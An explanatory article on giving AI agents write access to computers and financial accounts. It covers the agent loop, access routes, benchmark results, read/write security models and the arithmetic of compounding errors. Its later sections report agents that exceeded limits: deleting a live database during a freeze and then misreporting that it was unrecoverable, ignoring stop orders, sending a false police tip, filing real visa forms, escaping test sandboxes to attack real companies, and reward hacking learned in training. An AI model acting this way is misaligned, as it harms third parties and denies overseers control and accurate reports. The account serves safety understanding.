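# Giving AI Models Write Access to Computers and Financial Accounts

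## How a language model comes to act on a computer or an account

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in recent versions images, and produces text. On its own it can explain how to cancel a subscription but cannot cancel one. An AI agent is a language model that a second program runs in a loop. The second program carries out the operations specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. What an agent can do depends on its access. Read access is permission to obtain information from a system without changing it, for example by searching an inbox or looking up a bank balance. Write access is permission to change the system, for example by editing or deleting a file, sending a message, placing an order or moving money.

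Ordinary software has had write access for decades. A standing order, for example, pays the rent every month unsupervised, but a person has set the payee, amount and date in advance. An agent works out its steps as it goes, based on what it has read so far. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, gives two reasons agents are harder to control than older programs. They are nondeterministic, so the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions, and the range of actions they might take has no fixed limit.

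### The loop

Suppose a user asks whether their electricity bill has come. The host program, which is the software around the model, passes the question to the model along with a list of available operations, each with a name, a short description and the details it needs. The model can reply in prose or produce a tool call, a structured request for one of those operations. Here the tool call might consist of the name "search_mail" and the search words "electricity bill".

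The tool call is only text at this stage, and nothing has been sent to the mail server. The host program reads the request and checks that the operation exists, that the details fit, and that the user's settings allow it. Some host programs also ask the user to approve the request. If the request passes, the host program contacts the mail server and presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that the server accepts as proof of who is acting. The server returns the matching messages, the host program adds them to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model may then request another operation, such as opening one of the messages, or write an answer. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the host program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

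Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, a test of agents on desktop software, write this loop in the notation of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. At step *t* the computer is in some state *s*ₜ. The model receives an observation *o*ₜ, perhaps a screenshot, which covers only part of that state, and produces an action *a*ₜ. A transition function *T* fixes what comes next:

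*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The model supplies only the action *a*ₜ. *T* is the behaviour of the computer and its software. In OSWorld, an action is a line of code such as "click(300, 540)". The test environment receives it as a string of characters, and a separate component executes it.

The same model can therefore be unable to act in one product and able to empty an account in another, depending on the host program and the credentials that program holds. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch text for a personal agent, describes one arrangement. Muse can use credentials kept in secure storage without seeing them, and a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Hiding a password from the model keeps the password out of the model's text, where it might leak, but doesn't prevent a badly chosen action, because the server receives a valid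 credential even when the action is a bad one. That is presumably why Meta also uses the Sentinel.

Search results return to the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the agent treats as an instruction.

### Three routes to access

The tidiest way to connect a model to an account is through a programming interface, a set of operations that a service offers to other software. The user logs in at the service itself and agrees to a connection, and the service issues the host program a token. Each token has a scope, the list of operations it allows. This usually follows the OAuth standard, which spares the user from giving the agent a password. A token for an email account might allow reading only, or reading and sending, and Meta offers Muse users this choice. The advantage is that the service enforces the scope.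 If the model outputs a request to send a message and the host program forwards it with a read-only token, the mail server rejects it regardless of the model's reasoning.

A second route is the command line, where a program sends text commands to the operating system. This one tool can replace many specific ones, since a command can copy a file, install a program or wipe a folder. The agent usually inherits the rights of the user account it runs under, including access to any credentials left on the disk. Text commands also suit language models. In Xie and colleagues' first tests in 2024, models tended to do better on tasks that relied on the command line than on office work that required clicking in a spreadsheet.

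The third route is through the screen. The host program sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a mouse movement or keystrokes, and the host program carries them out. In OSWorld, the model can move the mouse, click, drag, scroll, type, and press a key or a combination of keys. It can also signal that it is waiting, that the task is finished, or that the task is impossible. These actions are enough to operate almost anything a person can operate. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, a report on the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, says the practical appeal is that developers no longer have to build a connection for each application.

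The third route has no built-in limits on what an agent can do. Once a browser is logged in to a bank, an agent using it can do whatever the customer can. The bank cannot easily tell which of them is acting, which is part of why JPMorgan Chase moved in October 2026 to block outside agents. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they could set some permissions for chatbots connected by tokens, but they found no way to define browser permissions for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser.

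Whichever route an agent takes, its developers can confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and accounts it can reach. A common form is the virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Xie and colleagues chose virtual machines so that an agent could not do irreversible damage to the real computer, and because a saved snapshot restores the simulated one in moments. Muse also runs on its own virtual machine, in Meta's cloud. But restoring a snapshot recovers only what was inside the machine, so it cannot undo a sent email or a payment. A useful personal agent needs access to accounts outside the sandbox.

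### One electricity bill at three levels of access

Take a bill of $140, due on Friday, with the notice somewhere in the user's inbox.

A text-only model can explain where to find the account number on a bill and how to add a payee in a typical banking app, but the user makes every change to the bank account. If the model gets the app's menus wrong, the user reaches the wrong screen and notices.

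A model with read access to the inbox and the bank account can find the notice, look up the balance and report that $140 is due on Friday and the account holds $912. Hong (2026) reported in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that Muse users can already connect their accounts through Plaid, a financial technology company, to share balances, transactions and investment holdings. Mistakes become a little harder to catch at this level because a user who trusts the summary may never open the bill. The user still has to make the payment.

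An agent with write access can go on to pay the bill. It requests a payment with a payee, an amount and a date, and the host program submits the request with the user's credential. The bank takes $140 from the account and returns a confirmation number, and the model writes a message confirming the payment. If the inbox also held last month's bill for $210 and the model took the amount from that one, the tool call would still be well formed and the credential still valid, so the bank would send $210. The user would learn of the error afterwards, if at all.

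The same model could be used in all three cases, and actual products often fall between the second and the third. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to Hong, the assistants could place trades only with the user's approval and could not make payments or withdraw money. Muse checks with the user before a purchase and can pay through Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card that hides the real card details.

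### From WebGPT to Muse

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early language model with this kind of loop. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by issuing text commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages in a simple browser. It was built to read the web and write answers with references, so its access was close to read-only.

ChatGPT plugins followed in March 2023. A company could describe its programming interface to ChatGPT, and the model could then call it during a conversation. Early partners included Expedia, a travel site, and Zapier, which links thousands of applications, including Gmail. Plugins brought tool calls and some write access to a product that millions of people already used, but only where a company had built the connection.

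Anthropic removed that condition in October 2024 with computer use, an experimental feature for developers. Its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet took screenshots as input and returned cursor positions and keystrokes, so in principle it could work with any program on the screen. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator offered a similar ability to paying subscribers in the United States. It used a browser on OpenAI's own servers and gave control back to the user for logins and payment details.

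In March 2026, OpenAI built this ability into a general model, GPT-5.4, instead of offering it as a separate product. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities* says the model can work across spreadsheets, documents and presentations. On September 8, 2026, Meta released Muse, which Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) counts among the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. Muse is free for most uses and takes requests through its own app or WhatsApp. It keeps working after users close the app and notifies them when something changes or when it needs approval, so they will often be doing something else while it works, rather than watching the browser as they could with Operator.

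### What OSWorld shows about ability

Wider access matters more because agents have become better at using it. The OSWorld benchmark gives the longest public record of their progress. It consists of 369 tasks in real software on Ubuntu, including a web browser, an email program, office applications and an image editor. Each task comes with a plain-language instruction and starts from a prepared state that resembles half-finished work. When the agent stops, a script checks the result. For example, if the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script checks whether any remain. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response to those is to say so.

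As a human baseline, Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had not used the software before. The students completed 72.36% of them, in a median time of just under two minutes. The best model in the 2024 paper, a version of GPT-4 that read a text description of the screen, completed 12.24%. With screenshots alone, no model reached 6%.

The table shows the rise since then. The October 2024 figure comes from GReverse, a technology site, and the later ones come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the test team's verified results.

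| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 31.3% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The highest score on that list, 90.2% in July 2026, belongs to a system from the company Intelligence Indeed that could write code as well as click. The scores are not perfectly comparable. According to the *OSWorld* website, the team repaired faulty tasks in July 2025, and the human baseline predates the repair. Later models were also allowed more steps. The 2024 runs stopped after 15, and most recent ones after 100. The higher limit explains part of the rise but far from all of it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% when limited to 15 steps.

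Most of these tasks take about two minutes in a single program, so a score of 86% is weak evidence that an agent can handle long ones. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, pull the correct amount from messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, react to a new message that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows, although the same model scored 83.5% on the older test.

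That figure was soon out of date. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put the new model at 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That score includes partial credit for each checkpoint an agent gets right, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on the same scale. Scores for completing whole tasks are still much lower. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for whole tasks, on a run with modified tasks and grading.

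For an agent with write access, the stricter number is usually more relevant, because a payment to the right company on the right day for the wrong amount would pass most of its checkpoints. *OSWorld 2.0* found that the June models lost track of constraints in the instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed where they could have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They seldom failed because of clumsy clicks. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. With the electricity bill, such an agent might read the notice on Monday, miss the supplier's correction on Tuesday, and pay the old amount on Wednesday.

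## What separates reading from writing

A read leaves a system's state unchanged, and a write changes it. In OSWorld's notation, a read gives *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ. Adding an appointment to an empty calendar is therefore a write, although it destroys nothing.

If this definition is taken literally, hardly any operation counts as a read. An operating system may record when a program last opened a file, and a bank logs each balance check. When people call an operation a read, they usually mean that it doesn't change the part of the state that somebody cares about, such as the contents of the file or the money in the account. People can disagree about which part that is. For example, when an agent opens an email, the mail program may mark the message as read. The text stays the same, but a user who treats unread messages as a to-do list has lost an item from it.

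A write also takes place in stages, and it can fail between them. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, distinguishes between sending a request, the remote service committing the change to its records, and the user getting the intended result. Suppose a host program sends a request to pay a $140 electricity bill, and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The bank may have made the payment or may never have received the request, and the error message looks the same in both cases. If the agent tries again and the first request had gone through, the supplier receives $280. A test that checked only the agent's final message would count this as a success, because the supplier did get its money. By contrast, repeating a failed read usually takes only a little extra time.

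### Confidentiality and integrity

In computer security, a bad read harms confidentiality, which means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. A bad write harms integrity, which means that data stays correct and only authorised changes affect it. Researchers working for the United States military modelled both in the 1970s, and their models help explain why agents are hard to secure.

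Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid the foundations of the confidentiality model that now bears their names. In it, each file and each program has a level, from unclassified up to top secret, and a program may not read anything above its own level. That rule is not enough, because a program with top-secret clearance could read a top-secret file and copy it into a public one. The model therefore has a second rule, which restricts writing: a program may not write to anything below its own level. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) quote a more exact wording from 1976. If a program has permission to observe object 1 and to alter object 2 at the same time, then

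level(object 1) ≤ level(object 2)

So the danger comes from holding the two permissions together.

Kenneth Biba reversed both rules in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. His levels rank data by how trustworthy it is. A program may not write to anything more trustworthy than itself, and it may not read anything less trustworthy, because bad input could corrupt what it writes later.

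Slides for Purdue University's course *Access Control* point out that a program cannot leak a secret without reading it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. A user can therefore keep an agent from leaking a medical file by never letting it see the file. Limiting what an agent can read does not protect the integrity of data it can edit. An agent with permission to edit a spreadsheet can fill it with wrong numbers whatever else it can see, so the user has to place some trust in the agent itself.

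Suppose an agent finds an electricity bill in a user's inbox and pays it. Anyone can send mail to that inbox, so under Biba's rules an agent that reads it should not be able to write to anything as important as a bank account. The agent also reads the bank balance, so under Bell and LaPadula's rules it should not be able to email strangers. A useful personal agent does all of these things. Bell and LaPadula's model makes an exception for "trusted subjects", programs that may write below their own level, but only if someone has shown that they deserve it. A user who connects an agent to an inbox and a bank account is in effect granting that exception without the proof.

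### The web's "safe" requests

The people who write the web's technical standards faced a version of this problem long before language models, because search engines use programs that open every link they find. Every request to a web server includes a method, a word for the request's purpose. GET asks for a page, POST sends data for the server to process, PUT replaces whatever is at an address, and DELETE removes it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, defines a method as "safe" if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that the program making the request neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. Of these four methods, only GET is safe.

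This definition depends on what the program requested, which may differ from what the request actually does. A server adds a line to its log for every GET request, and the log could in principle fill the disk and crash the machine. Opening an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Fielding counts both requests as safe, since the program did not ask for those effects and nobody can hold it accountable for them. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen when an agent follows a link.

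The definition also relies on website owners to follow the standard. Some content-editing software puts the action in the address itself, as in "page?do=delete". An ordinary GET request to that address looks like a read but deletes a page. The standard requires the owner to disable such actions for safe methods such as GET. If the owner forgets, a program that visits every link on the site may delete pages, and so could an agent exploring the site to learn how it works.

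Requests that only read can also be mistaken for writes. Many sites use POST for long searches that change nothing, because the length of an address is limited. A host program that allowed GET and blocked POST would stop those searches while letting "page?do=delete" through. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) partly solves this problem by defining a new method, QUERY, that carries data as POST does but counts as safe. QUERY is safe only "with regard to the target resource", so the server may still create something else while answering, such as a stored copy of the results at a new address.

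The standard also defines a second property, idempotence, that bears on the double payment. A method is idempotent if making the same request several times has the same intended effect as making it once. PUT is idempotent, since replacing an old phone number twice with the same new one still leaves the new one in place. POST is not, so a program should not retry it automatically unless it can determine that the repeat is harmless or that the first attempt never took effect. For the electricity bill, that means checking the account's recent transactions before trying again.

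### Where the line leaks

The web standard shows that a label such as "read-only" can describe a resource incorrectly. More often, the label is correct and the problem comes from something it does not cover.

Requesting a page sends a message to whoever owns it. The address often contains the user's search terms, and a browser may also pass on the address of the page the user came from, which Fielding warns can reveal browsing history. An agent that looks up a rare illness along with the user's postcode tells the site's owner something about the user, even though no attacker is involved and no file changes. An agent that had just looked up a $912 bank balance could also request "example.com/?balance=912". That request is a read by the web's definition, but Bell and LaPadula would class it as a write to a less secret place, because the owner of example.com can now find the balance in a log.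 Reschke and colleagues note that systems are more likely to log the address of a request than its contents, which is one reason to send sensitive searches by QUERY instead.

General tools cause a different problem because the same tool can both read and write. On a Linux command line, `cat notes.txt` displays the contents of notes.txt, while `cat notes.txt > budget.txt` replaces everything in budget.txt with those contents. Both commands use the same program, so giving an agent the command line to search files normally lets it overwrite them too. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, found a coding agent whose planning mode blocked its file editor but left the command line available.

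A read-only permission restricts only the resource it applies to. An agent with read-only access to a bank account and full access to an inbox cannot move money, but it can email the user's last 90 days of transactions to the wrong accountant. Each permission might look reasonable when checked separately. Microsoft's guidance on permissions for agents describes how access can also expand over time. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the first task only involves looking. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and instead of redesigning the role, it grants more access than the job needs. Microsoft recommends separate roles, or separate tools, for gathering evidence and for making changes.

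Finally, a model with no access can still cause a write if a person follows its advice. A user who asks how to free up disk space may run a deletion command from the answer without understanding it, and the file is lost just as if an agent had deleted it. Having a person run the command adds a delay and a chance to notice a mistake, but these help less when the person follows every instruction, much as approval prompts help less when an agent's user approves everything.

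### What read access alone can cost

Read access can be harmful too. A list of bank transactions may reveal the name of a clinic, a political donation, a salary and the places where the user usually spends Saturday. With a cloud-based agent such as Meta's Muse, this material passes through the provider's machines, so the user has to trust the provider's staff and security as well as the model.

The risk from reading grows when an agent combines sources. Microsoft points out that when an agent is connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each connection can look low-risk, yet the agent can link data across all four. It may also summarise a document for people who aren't allowed to open it. Suppose a manager keeps notes on planned redundancies in a folder that the agent can read. A colleague asks the agent what is happening in the department next quarter, and the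 answer draws on the notes, even though the agent has changed nothing in the folder.

In one study of real use, a action that reads data was rated riskier than some that write it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to rate 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents on a scale from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm), then averaged the scores of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, while installing bug fixes on live web applications scored 3.6 and trading cryptocurrency without supervision scored 2.2.

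The numbers are only rough, since a model assigned them to single actions out of context, and some of the actions may have been simulated. But their order makes sense, because a team can usually withdraw a bad fix within minutes, while a hospital cannot take back a diagnosis once a stranger has seen it. For a single action, the sensitivity of the data can matter more than whether the action is a read or a write.

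### Why a bad write is usually worse

A bad write does harm directly, whereas a bad read generally does harm only when the information reaches the wrong person or affects a decision. If an agent misreads a bill but the user checks the bill before paying, the error does no harm.

The most obvious difference is that some writes cannot be undone. A write is reversible if a later operation can restore the earlier state without too much expense or effort. That state includes people as well as files, so restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message records the user's consent too late, while a step that only reads may need no interruption.

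Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. In Anthropic's sample, Claude classified 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, as irreversible. But the sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work. For an assistant that handles mail and shopping, the share of irreversible actions would presumably be higher.

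Writes also affect people who never agreed to use an agent. Shi and DiFranzo give the examples of an agent altering a colleague's work or cancelling another passenger's travel. The user has a record of what the agent did, but the passenger may have no notice of the change, no reference number and nobody obvious to complain to.

The faster an agent acts, the more errors it can make before anyone reacts. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to loosely monitor the work, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A person who returns after 45 minutes is reviewing a series of changes already made, the first of which may have been wrong.

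A mistake in a chat answer often disappears with the conversation, but a mistake in a file stays there for other programs, other people and the agent itself to read as fact. Later steps may then depend on it. Suppose an agent records $210 as the normal monthly electricity bill in a budget spreadsheet, when the right figure is $140. Next month it checks a new bill for $210 against the spreadsheet, finds that they match and pays. The check has made the wrong figure seem more reliable. Biba's rule against reading less trustworthy data was meant to prevent this kind of contamination.

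A test that checks only what a model says can easily miss such errors. *SABER* (2026) places coding agents in working project folders and judges both their actions and the folder's final state. It concludes that an agent has to preserve the project through many steps of legitimate work as well as refuse unsafe requests.

### Four writes compared

How bad a write can be varies a great deal, as four ordinary examples show.

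| Write | Way back | Who else it affects | When an error shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit to a local draft | Undo, or an earlier version | Nobody, until someone shares the draft | At the next reading |
| Sent email | None once someone has read it, though a correction can follow | The recipient, and anyone they forward it to | Often when somebody replies |
| Deleted backup | Another copy, if one exists | Everyone who relies on the data | When the original fails |
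| Payment | Depends on the payment method and sometimes on the recipient | The payee | At the next look at the account, or when the payee complains |

An email can't be taken back once it is sent, even if it contains exactly the same words as a draft that could still be changed or deleted. Some mail services offer to "undo" a sent message, but they do it by holding the message for a few seconds before it leaves. An agent can likewise prepare a draft and wait, doing most of the work of writing an email while leaving the irreversible step to the user.

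Deleting a backup differs from the other examples because files still open and programs still run, so nothing seems wrong at first. The harm appears when a disk fails or the agent makes another mistake and the user needs the old copy. Deleting a backup therefore makes other errors harder to reverse, including ones that have already happened. The effect of a "delete" command also varies. Under the HTTP standard, a DELETE request removes the link between an address and its content, and the server may or may not destroy the content itself. An agent may use the same command on a service that moves files to a recycle bin, from which they are easy to restore, and on one that wipes storage immediately, which makes recovery difficult.

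A payment falls between the email and the draft, because some payments can be reversed and others can't. Even a fully refunded payment can do harm. If the agent sends the rent money to the electricity supplier, the refund may arrive a week after the landlord has charged a late fee.

Finding out how a particular agent recovers from a wrong action is likely to be hard. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar public sources about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the agent reached its tools, but only 2 clearly showed how it recovered from a wrong action. They chose unusually detailed sources, so the typical document may be even less informative. Developers may, however, have recovery systems that they don't describe publicly.

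### The arithmetic of small error rates

An agent that takes many actions can be likely to make at least one mistake, even if each action rarely goes wrong. The figures in the examples below are invented, and are only meant to show how the quantities combine.

Let *p* be the probability that any one action is harmful, and suppose the actions are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. One action goes well with probability 1 − *p*. All of *n* actions go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore

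1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each action independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 9.5% over 100 actions, 63% over 1,000 and 99.3% over 5,000. To reduce the chance over 1,000 actions to 10%, the error rate would have to fall to roughly one in 9,500.

The same formula applies to Anthropic's real figure. If irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the total and fell at random, an agent taking 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one. Most of those would be good actions. In practice they surely cluster, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that tidies code may send none. Even so, irreversible actions can be a small share of all actions and still occur in a large share of tasks.

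The chance of an error says nothing about its size or about how long it goes on. For that, a rough estimate of the expected loss is

expected loss ≈ *r* · *p* · *T* · *L* · (1 − *u*)

where *r* is the number of actions per hour, *p* the chance that one is harmful, *T* the hours until someone stops the agent, *L* the loss per harmful action and *u* the share of the loss that the user recovers.

Suppose the agent takes 200 actions an hour and *p* is again 0.001. It then takes a harmful action once every five hours on average. If each harmful action costs $50 and the user gets back 40%, the net loss is $30 each time. A user who stops the agent after five hours has an expected loss of $30. If the agent runs continuously for 60 days, or 1,440 hours, it takes an average of 288 harmful actions and the expected loss is $8,640.

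The agent is equally reliable in both cases, and only *T* differs. Halving the error rate would reduce the 60-day loss to $4,320, but noticing the problem on the first day would reduce it far more. A 60-day delay is plausible, since it took two months to detect and report a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia.

The formula probably understates the expected loss in the slow case, because it treats *u* as fixed. Recovery tends to get harder with time, as services overwrite old backups, deadlines for disputing a charge pass, and people build new work on the wrong data. If the user recovered only 10% after 60 days, the expected loss would be $12,960.

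An average value for *L* also doesn't show how much losses vary. An average of $50 could mean that every harmful action costs $50, or that 9,999 in 10,000 cost nothing and one costs $500,000. In the second case, 288 harmful actions carry roughly a 3% chance of at least one $500,000 loss, which would ruin a household that could easily absorb the losses in the first case. *L* also excludes harm to other people unless the person calculating it chooses to include it.

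### When errors come together

The weakest part of the first formula is its assumption that errors are independent. An agent that misunderstands an instruction will often make the same mistake every time the instruction applies. A wrong number in its notes can spoil every calculation that uses it. Running the task again may not help, since the same model with the same notes tends to repeat the mistake.

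The average error rate could still be one in a thousand if the errors bunched together. For example, nothing might go wrong in 99 of every 100 runs of 1,000 actions, while in the remaining run the agent misreads a rule and takes 100 harmful actions. The chance that a run includes at least one harmful action would then be 1%, rather than the 63% the formula gave.

The expected loss doesn't change, because averages add up the same way whether or not events are independent. At a net $30 per harmful action, the bad run costs $3,000, and one such run in 100 still averages $30 per run. But now most users lose nothing and conclude that the agent is safe, while a few lose $3,000.

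Bunching also makes the first error a much stronger sign that others will follow. When errors are independent, one wrong payment doesn't make another more likely. In the bunched example, after one wrong payment, the chance that any other action in the same run is harmful rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Noticing the first wrong payment and stopping the agent there would prevent nearly all of the remaining loss.

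Errors can cluster across users as well as within a run. Millions of people may rely on the same model, and if an update makes it slightly worse at telling an old bill from a new one, their agents will start making the same mistake at about the same time. A bank that had planned for a small, steady number of disputed payments could receive a year's worth in a week.

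## Agents that do more than they were asked

Overreach is an action by an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to pay an electricity bill might decide that the tariff is too high and move the household to another supplier. Even if the switch saves money, the household now has a contract that none of its members agreed to. Paying the wrong bill, by contrast, is a mistake in a task the user did assign.

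An agent can overreach without having secret aims. In most of the known cases, the agent was still working on its task when it did something it shouldn't have.

### A database and an inbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a browser-based programming platform. The agent could change both the code and the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live data.

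The command finished before Lemkin knew about it, so he had no chance to stop it. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had acted without permission and that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Both measures take away the access that made the deletion possible, so neither depends on the model obeying a freeze.

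In the second case, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected her email in February 2026 to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The agent had worked well on a small practice inbox. On her real inbox, she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she confirmed, but it started deleting messages in bulk. When she sent orders to stop from her phone, it continued, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut it down there.

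Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a conversation grows past that limit, many host programs replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her instruction to wait was lost in that step, so the model continued from a text that described a cleanup without that condition. Mail services usually keep deleted messages in a trash folder for some weeks, so much of the mail was probably recoverable, but Yue's public account was mainly about how hard the agent was to stop.

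Lemkin and Yue had each given an agent access that let it delete their data, then told it not to. Yue's use of the agent on a practice inbox had not revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

### Gaps in the request

No set of instructions covers everything, so an agent has to decide the rest itself. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled a gap in its instructions by sending a false witness statement to the police.

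Anthropic's Claude model was running an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but these prohibitions did not mention forms. One page described an unsolved murder and included a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description.

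The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Anthropic's explanation, that its instructions left out form submissions, is accurate but insufficient. Most people given the same instructions would see that they weren't allowed to invent a murder witness, and many would say that "anything destructive" already covered it.

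The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's October 9 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server or accessed data that a website offered only for a fee. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes forms that a model submitted to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. These appear to be the visa applications in *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). Claude filed 20 of them with the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and officials had processed none when the filings came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) attributes the filings to practice websites that failed to load, so the agents worked on the real one instead.

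Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and briefed the White House and the agencies involved. It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

An agent can ask the user about a gap in its instructions, but people find frequent questions annoying, so developers train agents to ask fewer. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, a model involved in two of the incidents below. One was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In September the company wrote that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake that had probably made the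 model worse at respecting limits.

### The drive to finish

The most serious incidents of 2026 came from security tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Cross, OpenAI disclosed a similar pattern in September. The July disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On September 9, Anthropic published a fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident.

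All four involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where to look. The models ran without the filters against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the aim was to measure what the models could do.

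| Model | Effect outside the test | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
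| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model identified the company as real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its allowance of text |

In each of these runs, the task had stalled. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions on the practice target without success. The research model's target had shut down automatically partway through. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally knocked its target offline and tried to quit the exercise, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and looked elsewhere between attempts.

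Anthropic calls the tendency recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. One experiment suggests that part of the remedy is simple. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction saying that the model could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time the replay began at the point where its target disappeared.

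Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points to training as the source of this tendency. Models learn by trial and error on many practice tasks, some of which are faulty, so that only cheating earns the reward. In a review that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its practice environments for problems, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the four incidents, and Anthropic says it found no definite root cause.

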